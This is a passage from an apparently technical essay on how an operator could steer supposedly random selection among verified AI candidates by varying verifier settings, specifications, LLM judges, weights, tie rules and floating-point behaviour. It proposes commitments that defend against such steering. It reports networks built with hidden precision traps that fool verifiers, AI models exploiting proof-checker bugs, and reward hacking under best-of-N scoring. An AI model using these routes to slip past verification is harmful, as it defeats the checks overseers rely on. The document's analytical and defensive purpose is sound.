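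A candidate is borderline if its verdict depends on a plausible choice of verifier version, setting or specification. This list has four such candidates. By changing the time limit, an operator can admit them only in order of difficulty, which allows five accepted sets. Selective retries are more dangerous because an operator who may rerun any check with a new internal seed might flip each borderline verdict separately, which allows up to 2⁴ = 16 accepted sets.

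Suppose the operator would be happy with any of three particular candidates that always pass. Adding the separate chances, as in the previous section's bound, gives a success rate of at most about 16% with five accepted sets and at most about 50% with sixteen. The 50% bound is loose because the remainder rule picks the same position from any two accepted sets of equal size.

Publishing a limit in seconds doesn't fully solve the problem, because run time depends on the machine as well as the candidate. With a published limit of 65 seconds, an operator who wanted to exclude candidate 7 could slow it down by running other jobs at the same time. Some solvers can count their own steps instead. Zhou and colleagues decided against such counts for their study, since they often leave out part of the work and aren't comparable between versions. Comparability doesn't matter once the operator has committed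 a single version, and the uncounted work mostly affects how long a run takes. A step limit is therefore probably the better choice for a draw, perhaps with a generous time limit as a backup.

### Wrong verdicts

In the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool by a single developer, gave 955 such answers. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they normally discover a wrong pass only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. The other five tools may also have made mistakes that no rival exposed.

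The check on a counterexample also has settings. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding and one with a tolerance of a millionth, because the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another that rounded differently. The tools in the main track had a total of 62 wrong or unsupported answers with no tolerance. The total rose to 495 with the tolerance, because more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted more passes. The tools in fifth and sixth place also swapped positions.

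For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the exact software versions for replaying counterexamples and stopped tolerating any error in a counterexample's input. They say these changes make borderline results reproducible within the contest but can't produce a verdict that would hold on every implementation. A selection procedure needs only reproducible results for a fair draw, but for safety it needs something closer to a verdict that holds on every implementation.

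Proof checkers are much simpler than solvers, but they can be wrong too. On 21 August, Lean (2026) released version 4.33.1, which closed several routes to a "proof" of a false statement:

- Older versions of an arithmetic library could give wrong results in rare cases.
- On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could corrupt the checker's memory.
- A comparison that should have failed could succeed if the checker had made two particular comparisons beforehand.

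So the library version, the hardware and the order of earlier work could each turn a rejection into a pass, though the last two did so only with a deliberately constructed input. The same release added a setting that limits the size of numbers, which can turn a pass into a rejection. The limit is 128 megabytes by default, and users can raise it with an environment variable.

Solvers have soundness bugs as well. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could have invalidated the verification of cryptographic programs. TBTL found and fixed the bug.

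A soundness fix gives the operator a stronger excuse to rerun the verification than any time limit does, because few people would defend keeping a verifier that accepts falsehoods. Lean's developers shipped four releases with such fixes between 22 July and 21 August 2026. In their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed one fix an hour after the bug was reported. An operator who held back a bug report until after the draw might therefore have an official reason to rerun the verification the same day.

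### The verified network and the one that runs

A verdict can also be correct for the exact mathematics but wrong for the program people go on to use. Computers round as they calculate, so the result depends on the precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but gives 1 in 64-bit.

Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker could exploit a difference in precision between the verifier and the running network. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity hid sums like the one above inside a network that classifies handwritten digits, so that the results determined whether the network behaved normally or gave wrong labels. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another was 0.11% accurate when a graphics card processed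 one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when the same card processed ten at once.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks. All ten missed the precision trap. Of the three traps that depended on the order of addition, all ten caught the easiest and missed the hardest. The misses were wrong verdicts about the running network, even though the verification methods are sound for an ideal network with exact arithmetic. Because the researchers planted the traps, the experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary networks. None of the environments they tried set off the hardest trap.

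A selection procedure therefore depends on both the hardware that runs the verifier and the hardware that will run the winner. Fixing the winner's hardware in advance makes the problem easier. Szász and colleagues argue that the usual bounding methods would be sound for a fully predictable machine if they followed its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. A verdict for one processor and batch size gives an outsider much less information about another.

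### Committing the verifier, or storing a proof for each candidate

One way to close all these choices is to commit the verifier together with everything that affects its answers. That means:

- the executable, the solver and every library they load;
- all options, environment variables, internal seeds and numerical tolerances;
- the limits on time, steps and memory, and the rule for retries and for "unknown";
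- the class of hardware, including how many jobs run at once;
- the query files themselves, which fix the order of the statements and the names of the symbols.

Anyone with similar hardware can then replay the verification and compare the verdicts.

The other way is to store a proof certificate for each accepted candidate. A certificate is a full record of the proof, which a small program can check step by step without searching. Once it exists, the solver that found the proof, its internal seed and its running time no longer matter. The operator commits the certificates and the checker, and outsiders recheck each proof against the specification and the world model.

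| | Commit the verifier | Store certificates |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider runs | The whole search, on matching hardware | A small checker |
| What a "pass" relies on | A sound verifier | A sound checker |
| Can an outsider confirm an "unknown"? | Yes, if the run is repeatable | No |
| Where it works | Any verifier that others can run | Verifiers that produce proofs |

Certificates are better evidence for a pass, as counterexamples are for a fail. But nothing certifies an "unknown". An operator who wants to keep a candidate out can put little effort into searching for its proof and truthfully report finding none. Only replaying the search can test that report, which is a reason to commit the verifier even where certificates exist.

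Certificates also aren't available everywhere. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of pass verdicts as a longer-term goal for their contest. Some of the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues allow are estimates of an upper bound on the probability of harm, which become accurate only as the computation continues. A candidate close to the threshold could pass after one hour and fail after two, so the operator would have to commit the length of the run and any random numbers it uses.

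A small checker is easier to trust than a large verifier, but the Lean bugs show that it still needs care. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 explain that some of the bugs worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the checker, so storing the proof in a file and checking it separately prevents them. Others work even with that precaution. Lean (2026) fixed one of these on 28 July. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. The August release blocked another false proof, which both checkers had accepted because they shared a flaw.

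The problem can also lie outside the checker's core. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's check marks next to it, caused by a flaw in a function for cutting up text. The operator should therefore commit everything the checker runs on, and preferably two or three independent checkers with a rule that all of them must accept. This matters more when an AI system writes the candidates and their proofs, since AI models have already found several of these bugs and built working exploits for at least one.

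### Committing the verdicts before the draw

A simpler approach is to run the verification first and publish the accepted set, or its hash, before anyone can know the seed. If $A$ stands for that set, the nine-input function from the first section shrinks to

$$c = G(A, D, T, M, E, r)$$

The verifier, the specification and the world model are all used before the seed appears. If the published verdicts are final, an upgrade, a longer limit or a lucky retry after the draw can't add or remove a candidate. The operator is then in the same position as the tax agency, whose draw includes every name on the published list. Committing to the verdicts also works with verifiers that nobody can replay exactly, because the draw uses the recorded verdicts. For the narrow purpose of stopping the operator from reacting to the seed, committed verdicts are as effective as a committed verifier, and there is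 far less to specify.

They don't show that the verdicts are honest. An operator can write "pass" next to a candidate that never went through the verifier, or exclude sound candidates by marking them "unknown". Suppose again that 3 of 100 candidates have a defect that the operator wants in use. If the operator marks 70 of the sound candidates "unknown" before the draw, the chance that a defective one wins rises from 3% to 10% (3 in 30), even though the draw is still fair. Certificates would expose a false "pass" if the checker is sound. To expose a false "unknown", outsiders need the verifier, its settings and a repeatable limit.

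The three measures therefore work best together. The operator commits the verifier and its settings, runs it, and then commits the verdicts and any certificates it produced, all before the seed exists. If a replay later gives a different verdict, the winner stands unless the published rules provide otherwise, and the disagreement is evidence about the operator or the verifier. A bug found after the draw still needs its own rule.

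The main drawback is that the operator has to verify every candidate, not only the winner. With a limit of 120 seconds each, a hundred candidates take at most 3 hours and 20 minutes on one machine, which is manageable. If proofs take days, an operator might prefer to draw first, verify only the winner and draw again if it doesn't pass. That saves nearly all the work, but it also lets the operator veto an unwelcome winner, because a busy machine or a tight time limit can make the verifier return "unknown".

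## The safety specification and the world model

An operator who has committed the verifier, including all its libraries, can still change the accepted set, and with it the winner, by changing the specification or the world model. The same verifier can correctly pass a candidate under one specification or world model and correctly reject it under another. The operator can move a threshold, add or drop a clause, reinterpret an ambiguous term, or revise the world model.

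### A limit of one in a million

Suppose the specification allows a serious failure with a probability of at most one in a million. The verifier has certified an upper bound on that probability for each of twelve candidates, shown here in millionths:

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure bound | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

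Seven candidates pass: 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Under the remainder rule from the software-update example, dividing the seed 123456789 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, which selects the second of the seven, candidate 3.

After the seed comes out, the operator "clarifies" the limit to two in a million. The figure of one in a million applied to each year, the operator explains, and these plans run for two years. Candidates 2, 5, 9 and 11 now pass as well. The remainder after dividing by 11 is 5, so candidate 6 wins. Smaller clarifications, about rounding, also change the result:

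| How the operator applies the limit | Number accepted | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in a million, no rounding | 7 | Candidate 3 |
| At most 1 in a million, bounds rounded to two significant digits | 8 | Candidate 8 |
| At most 1 in a million, bounds rounded to one significant digit | 9 | Candidate 1 |
| At most 2 in a million, no rounding | 11 | Candidate 6 |

All four winners have bounds below one in a million, so each would have passed without any clarification. Candidate 6 has a lower bound than candidate 3, which lets the operator present the change as a safety improvement.

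Raising the threshold, like extending the time limit, admits candidates only in a fixed order. Four candidates have bounds between one and two in a million, so thresholds in that range give five possible accepted sets, each with a different winner.

Regulators change thresholds like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit the expected number of casualties from a rocket launch to 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016, it replaced this with a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. A launch with a debris risk of 50 × 10⁻⁶ and almost no other risk would fail the old test and pass the new one. The FAA had also proposed writing the new limit with one significant digit. A calculated risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ would pass if an analyst rounded it the same way.

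The agency had a good reason to use fewer digits, since the calculations were uncertain. It also published its proposal two years before the final rule, and no draw depended on the outcome. But an operator who makes an equally sensible change after seeing the seed is choosing the winner.

### Clauses, meanings and assumptions

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for a sorting program that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input excludes that program without changing how the verifier works.

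Clauses offer more control over which candidates are accepted than a threshold does, because different clauses can exclude different candidates. If candidates must satisfy every clause, adding one can only shrink the accepted set, but five optional clauses, such as a ban on network access or a cap on memory, still allow up to 2⁵ = 32 accepted sets.

Reinterpretation is harder to detect because the specification's text stays the same and its hash still matches. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to "minimize harm", which could cover only physical harm or also emotional and reputational harm. An operator who switches between these readings changes the accepted set.

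A formal language leaves less room for this, but only once somebody has translated the rule into it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark of 161 programming tasks, each with an English description and an official specification in Lean. For 13 tasks, the description supported a defensible reading that differed from the official one. The researchers also took 105 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 had not matched the official specification under their improved prompt, and asked it for every admissible reading, up to four per task. It produced 290 specifications. An operator who commits an English description and formalises it after the draw could similarly have several specifications to choose from.

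Changing the world model can change the verdicts even when the specification's wording and meaning stay fixed. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan is safe in the world model, and the designers believe that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the plan should then be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, a plan with 900 steps has a failure bound of about 0.9 in a million, which is within the limit of one in a million. If the designers revise $\varepsilon$ to two in a billion, the bound rises to about 1.8 in a million and the plan fails, though plans of up to 500 steps still pass.

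People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could contain a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier could check each candidate against all of them. Adding one behaviour, such as a pedestrian running into the road, could disqualify some driving policies. They also suggest that a machine-learned world model could continue training while in use. Such a model might change between the publication of the list and the draw without anyone deciding to change it, so the operator has to commit a snapshot of the model, including its learned parameters, its assumed starting conditions and its error rates.

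### When an AI model reads the specification

Many safety rules are written only in ordinary language, and an AI model, usually called a judge, decides whether a candidate complies. Dalrymple and colleagues put this arrangement at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7 that ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide.

Such a judge's standard comes only partly from the written text. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the written definition of safety differed from the one they already had. Replacing the judge can therefore have the same effect as rewriting the specification. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), two models judged the same 3,534 clinical answers. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 answers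 unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 called safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. One would expect this pattern if the two models had different thresholds for calling an answer unsafe.

Changing to a new version of the same judge can have an even larger effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models as reviewers of scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points from an earlier version of Claude Opus to a later one, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the decision on at most five papers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the items selected as the top 30%.

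The operator also can't assume that the newer version is better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain from one MiniMax release to the next. A model's name doesn't always identify a version, either. The platform in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) served its models under names that could later point to something else.

The judge's prompt also affects its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them all to the same answers. Claude judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. For GPT-4.1's answers, the range was only 2.1 percentage points. The range also varied by topic and was 39.6 points for copyright and zero for harassment.

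In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges respond differently to real and cosmetic changes in a safety policy. Switching from strict to lenient wording flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should. Three annotators had agreed that moving the exceptions to the front of the policy preserved its meaning, but this change flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between reruns. GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model in the study, showed no such excess. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. An operator who only updates the version number at the top of a policy might therefore change the accepted set.

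A judge's verdicts can vary even when the judge and prompt stay the same. Weng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero, but two identical runs still disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge. With 100 candidates and independent verdicts, a rerun has about a 50% chance of changing at least one verdict at the lower rate and a 99.9% chance at the higher one.

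In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 decide which of two answers was better, or whether they tied. A rerun changed 21.2% of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only about one point. It changed 43.4% of the near-ties and about 5% of the clearest cases, so an operator could most easily flip the outcome for borderline candidates by running the judge again.

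Using several judges also leaves open how to combine their verdicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three frontier models checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Among the scenarios on which the OpenAI models differed most, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough. Verdicts also depend on whether a judge considers all the rules together or one at a time, according to *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026).

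When an AI judge decides who is eligible, the committed specification therefore has to include:

- the exact text of the rules, with headings and version numbers;
- the judge model, preferably as a hash of its weights;
- the full prompt, including how to read vague terms;
- the temperature, the other sampling settings and the number of runs;
- the rule that combines runs, judges and clauses into one verdict, and what happens if an answer is unreadable.

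Instructions for reading vague terms help. He and colleagues had five judge models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. On five of the most disputed rules, telling the judges to use the same interpretive strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly, generally reduced the disagreement. But no list of settings makes a hosted model fully repeatable, so the operator should also record the judge's verdicts before anyone can know the seed.

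### Specifications that miss the intent

A formal specification needs no judge, but it can fail to capture what its author wanted. Amster and colleagues' benchmark includes 182 pairs in which the formal contract doesn't match the English requirement, and a verifier passes the program in every one.

AI models now write many formal specifications. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty programs and descriptions of what the programs should do, and asked each model to write specifications for checking the programs against their descriptions. A faulty program should fail a check against a faithful specification. Only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that the faulty program passed, and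 27 of these followed the program's wrong behaviour instead of the description. The true rate of faithful specifications may be higher, since the tests could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. The researchers had also turned off the models' reasoning modes.

Sosso and colleagues got much better results from AI agents that had more time and tools. Depending on the model, the agents wrote arguably valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of the tasks, although these figures rely largely on the agents' own judgement. The audit found errors in about half of the human-written specifications (80 of 161), and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding.

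An AI system that sees the candidates before writing the specification may build their defects into it, as GPT-5.5 did with the faulty programs. Committing the specification before generating the candidates is therefore safer. The operator can also test the specification first with Amster and colleagues' method, in which one model translates it into English without seeing the requirement and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful specifications, the method was right 88% to 93% of the time.

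### Freezing a known flaw

These error rates support the strongest objection to committing a specification, which is that most specifications are incomplete, so the operator may be bound to a known flaw. Someone who finds the flaw an hour after the seed comes out has to choose between following a bad rule and making a correction that changes the winner.

The reply is that an improved specification should apply from the next draw. Similarly, the benchmark's 80 faulty specifications are being corrected in its next release. Waiting often does little harm. If the flaw wrongly excludes good candidates, the current draw has fewer options but puts nobody in danger. If the flaw lets in 3 bad candidates out of 100, a uniform random draw still has a 97% chance of avoiding them, and once people know about the flaw, they can check whether the winner has it. If the winner doesn't, an immediate correction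 would only replace one sound winner with another, and the operator could work out which candidate would win before announcing the correction.

The operator can also take steps so that fewer flaws come up after the draw. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications and having AI systems look for cases where two proposed specifications differ. An operator could do this before committing and admit only the candidates that pass under every plausible reading. In the example with twelve candidates, this would leave the seven with bounds below one in a million.

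But the reply fails if the winner has the flaw and the flaw makes it dangerous. Suppose the candidates are programs that screen DNA orders, the specification omits a class of toxins, and the winning program would approve orders for them. Correcting the specification for next month's draw would not stop the program from approving those orders this month. The reply also fails if there won't be a next draw, or if the winner could do irreversible damage before it.

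An error in the world model can be even worse, because it may invalidate every candidate's guarantees at once. Nora Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme plan calls for checking during operation whether observations still fit the model, but this check might reveal the error only after the draw.

In these cases the operator should not use the winner, but that doesn't justify letting the operator edit the specification and rerun the selection on the same seed. A cancellation rule committed in advance can let the operator block a dangerous winner without letting them choose its replacement.

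## The weighting distribution and the rule for ties

Committing the verifier, the specification and the world model fixes which candidates are in the draw, but not each one's chance of winning. An operator who can adjust the odds or the rule for ties after seeing the seed can change the winner without changing any of the verifier's verdicts.

### Why a draw may have unequal odds

Equal odds are the simplest choice, but they make no use of what the operator knows about a candidate beyond the fact that it passed. Always taking the top scorer relies too heavily on the scores, which contain errors. The highest of many scores is likely to belong to a candidate whose score is too high. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models of the kind that control robots, the more candidate actions the system scored, the more it favoured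 actions with overoptimistic scores.

A weighted draw, or "soft" selection, gives high scorers most of the probability without letting any single score decide. Without any selection, the model completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. Some soft settings, applied to 75 candidate actions, raised that rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting, closer to equal odds, lost most of the gain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that this kind of hedging helps when a system selects among a language model's answers, and it introduces an algorithm to find the best degree of softness. The right setting therefore depends on the task and the scorer, and an operator could defend a range of values.

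### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a weighted draw with a provable limit on how much hidden harm it can do. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of probabilities that people already consider fairly safe, such as how likely a human is to take each action. It ranks the options by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and samples from that part. If the base distribution gives 100 accepted candidates equal probability and $q$ is 0.1, the quantilizer draws evenly from the ten highest scorers.

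Let $B(a)$ be the base probability of option $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally defines $Q(a)$ as $B(a)/q$ for options above the cutoff and zero for options below it. The option at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than $B(a)/q$. So no option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

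The guarantee follows in one line. Suppose each option has a cost $\ell(a)$ that the score doesn't capture, that this cost is never negative, and that its average under the base distribution is $C$. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\ell(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{B(a)}{q}\,\ell(a) \;=\; \frac{C}{q}$$

With $q$ = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, however inaccurate the score is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on $Q(a)/B(a)$ gets a higher expected score.

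The assumption about costs matters because Carey showed that if the unmeasured effects could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, the quantilizer would have no guarantee, and only copying the base distribution would have one. In Carey's experiments on three simulated control tasks and games, quantilizers did better than systems that simply maximised the score, all of which gamed it, but clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. MIRI adds that the method depends heavily on the base distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games.

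### How open alternatives weaken the bound

Taylor and Carey analyse a single fixed procedure. An operator who has left $K$ procedures open can look at all $K$ winners once the seed is out and pick the one they like. Extending the bound to this case takes one more step. Because costs are never negative, the cost of the operator's pick is at most the sum of the costs of all $K$ winners. If each procedure is a $q$-quantilizer on the same base distribution, each winner has an expected cost of at most $C/q$, so

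$$\text{expected cost of the operator's pick} \;\le\; K\,\frac{C}{q}$$

This is the general bound for $K$ alternatives applied to costs, and it too holds however the procedures are related.

Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to 1,000 candidates. One of them would do the worst possible harm, with a cost of 1, and the others would do none, so $C$ = 0.001. Suppose also that the harmful candidate scores among the top 100. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 draws from those 100.

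| Open procedures ($K$) | Bound $KC/q$ | Chance of reaching the harmful candidate, if the procedures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |

At $K$ = 100 the bound is uninformative, because the cost can't exceed 1 anyway. A hundred procedures can reach the harmful candidate with certainty if they differ only in the number they add to the position drawn, as in the earlier example with 1,000 candidates.

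If the value of $q$ is also left open, each alternative adds its own $C/q$ to the bound. An operator who hasn't settled whether $q$ is 0.1, 0.05 or 0.02 has a bound of 10$C$ + 20$C$ + 50$C$ = 80$C$, or 0.08 in this example.

*when to use quantilization* explains why the guarantee depends on the largest ratio between an option's chance of selection and its base probability. If a strategy makes any option much more likely than the base distribution does, all of the hidden cost could be in that option. For an ordinary quantilizer, this worst case may never arise. But an operator who knows that a candidate has a defect and wants that candidate in use would produce the worst case deliberately, by using all $K$ alternatives on it.

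### Moving the boundaries between candidates

One common way to make a weighted draw is to lay the weights end to end on the interval from 0 to 1 and select the candidate whose segment contains the value given by the seed. With 100 equal weights, candidate 1 occupies the segment from 0 to 0.01, candidate 2 from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. A seed value of 0.377 selects candidate 38, whose segment runs from 0.37 to 0.38.

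Suppose the operator prefers candidate 39. Cutting each of the first 38 weights by 0.8%, from 0.01 to 0.00992, is more than enough. This moves the boundary between candidates 38 and 39 from 0.38 to 0.37696. The operator shares the weight removed among the other 62 candidates, and the same seed selects candidate 39. A table that gave the weights as percentages to one decimal place would show 1.0% for all 100 candidates before and after the change.

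Making a distant candidate win takes a much larger change. For candidate 90 to win, its lower boundary would have to move from 0.89 to 0.377, a shift of about 0.51. The first 89 candidates would have to lose 58% of their combined weight. Outsiders who had seen any earlier version of the weights would notice.

If outsiders would accept changes of up to 10% in any weight, the operator could adjust the weights so that this seed selected any of eight candidates, numbers 35 to 42. An operator who wanted any one of three candidates scattered at random through the list would then have about a 22% chance of being able to select one, compared with 3% in an honest draw.

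That calculation assumes someone edits each weight separately by hand. In practice, a formula usually produces the weights, and changing one setting in it can move every boundary at once. Suppose the operator ranks the 100 candidates from best to worst and makes each weight a fixed percentage lower than the one before.

| Drop in weight from one candidate to the next | Winner for the seed value 0.377 |
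|---|---|
| None | Candidate 38 |
| 1% | Candidate 28 |
| 2% | Candidate 20 |
| 3% | Candidate 15 |

By varying the drop between 0% and 3%, the operator can make any of the 24 candidates from 15 to 38 the winner. The operator can give a respectable reason for any drop in that range, since a steeper drop rewards quality and a gentler one protects against errors in the scores. If the operator publishes the rule as "better candidates get better odds" and leaves the percentage for later, the draw constrains them very little.

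### Ties at the cutoff

Suppose an operator scores the accepted candidates from 1 to 10 and draws evenly from the best ten. Four candidates score 10 and 25 score 9. The four take the first four places, which leaves six places for 25 equally good candidates. The number of possible shortlists is

$$\binom{25}{6} = 177{,}100$$

For a given seed, most of these shortlists lead to the same few winners, so 177,100 overstates the operator's control, though it is still considerable. If the operator lists the shortlist in order of score and the seed picks one of the ten places, there is a 60% chance that the place is for a candidate with a score of 9. The operator can then put any of the 25 in that place. A fair tie-break before the draw would have given each of them a 2.4% chance of winning (a 6 in 25 chance of making the shortlist, then a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn). By settling the tie afterwards,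 the operator can raise a chosen favourite's chance to 60%.

Quantilizer theory doesn't specify how to order ties. Following Taylor's original paper, Carey notes that options with the same estimated value "may be ordered arbitrarily". This is fine in theory because the bound $C/q$ holds for every possible order, as long as nobody picks the order in response to the seed.

Breaking ties by a fixed attribute still leaves the operator many attributes to choose from. Researchers who evaluate search engines have met the same problem. *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (2018) reports that the organisers of a series of tests on searching tweets found that how ties were broken could greatly affect the measured results. Tweets are short, so many of them get the same score. Listing tied tweets newest first improved the results and also suited the task. An operator could defend "newest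 first" for AI candidates in the same way, but could just as easily defend "shortest first" or "cheapest first".

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses a version of the quantilizer that doesn't require ordering the options tied at the cutoff. Those options share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. In the example, each candidate with a score of 10 gets a probability of 0.1, and the 25 candidates with a score of 9 share the remaining 0.6, which gives them 0.024 each. Averaging over all 177,100 shortlists gives the same probabilities. This version leaves the operator no shortlist to choose after the draw. The candidates still need an order on the interval from 0 to 1, which is part of the seed-to-choice mapping.

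### Rounded and unstable scores

The 25 candidates tied on 9 may be tied only because the operator rounds scores to whole numbers. Before rounding, one could have scored 9.4 and another 8.6. With one decimal place, most of the ties would disappear and there might be only one possible shortlist. The operator can create or remove ties by choosing how to round, and reporting one decimal place is easy to defend.

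Computer rounding, which the altered digit classifiers relied on, can also create or remove ties. Many AI models calculate in 16-bit number formats to save memory and time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that two common 16-bit formats both store 1.00012 as exactly 1, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps the difference. In BF16, the less precise of the two, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives about 1.0078 if the software adds the 1 last, and 1 otherwise. Two candidates with the same three components could therefore tie on one machine and differ on another.

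When a language model does the scoring, small differences like this can grow. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if the two most probable tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny error can swap their order. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same model on the same question, both set to always take the most probable token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

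The experiment covered four models, each run under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one reasoning model using BF16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With FP32, it didn't vary at all. On two other tests, the standard deviation with FP32 was below 0.4 points for every model.

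Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a graphics card repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results identical to the last bit, even over a thousand repetitions. Drawing on the lab's work, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the variation in answers often comes from the server, which groups requests from different users into batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the card adds numbers. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests to a standard server produced 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the key operations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same, though processing was somewhat slower.

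*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation for why a prompt can produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch. In a draw, a candidate's score can therefore depend on how busy the server is, and an operator who runs the server can make it busy.

The weights can change even if the text stays the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem as a shift in the model's token probabilities, which can affect results whether or not the model always takes the top token. If the operator turns those probabilities into weights, each rerun produces slightly different weights, and the interval example shows that slight differences can change the winner. If there are 100 candidates and a rerun moves each of the 99 boundaries between them by 0.0001, about 1 seed in 100 will give a different winner. A single accidental rerun is therefore unlikely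 to change the result, but an operator who knows the seed can keep rerunning the model until the nearest boundary crosses the seed.

*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) proposes two remedies for accidental ties in search results. The first is to calculate the final score at higher precision, which removes most ties with almost no overhead. The second is to report the average result over all possible orders of the tied items, along with the range. The proportional rule for ties applies the same kind of averaging to a draw.

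Neither remedy stops an operator from rescoring the candidates after the seed is revealed. To prevent this, the operator should commit the scores before the draw and treat them as final, as with the verifier's verdicts. The scores should be expressed as whole numbers of a small unit, perhaps thousandths, so that nobody has to round them later.

### Duplicate candidates

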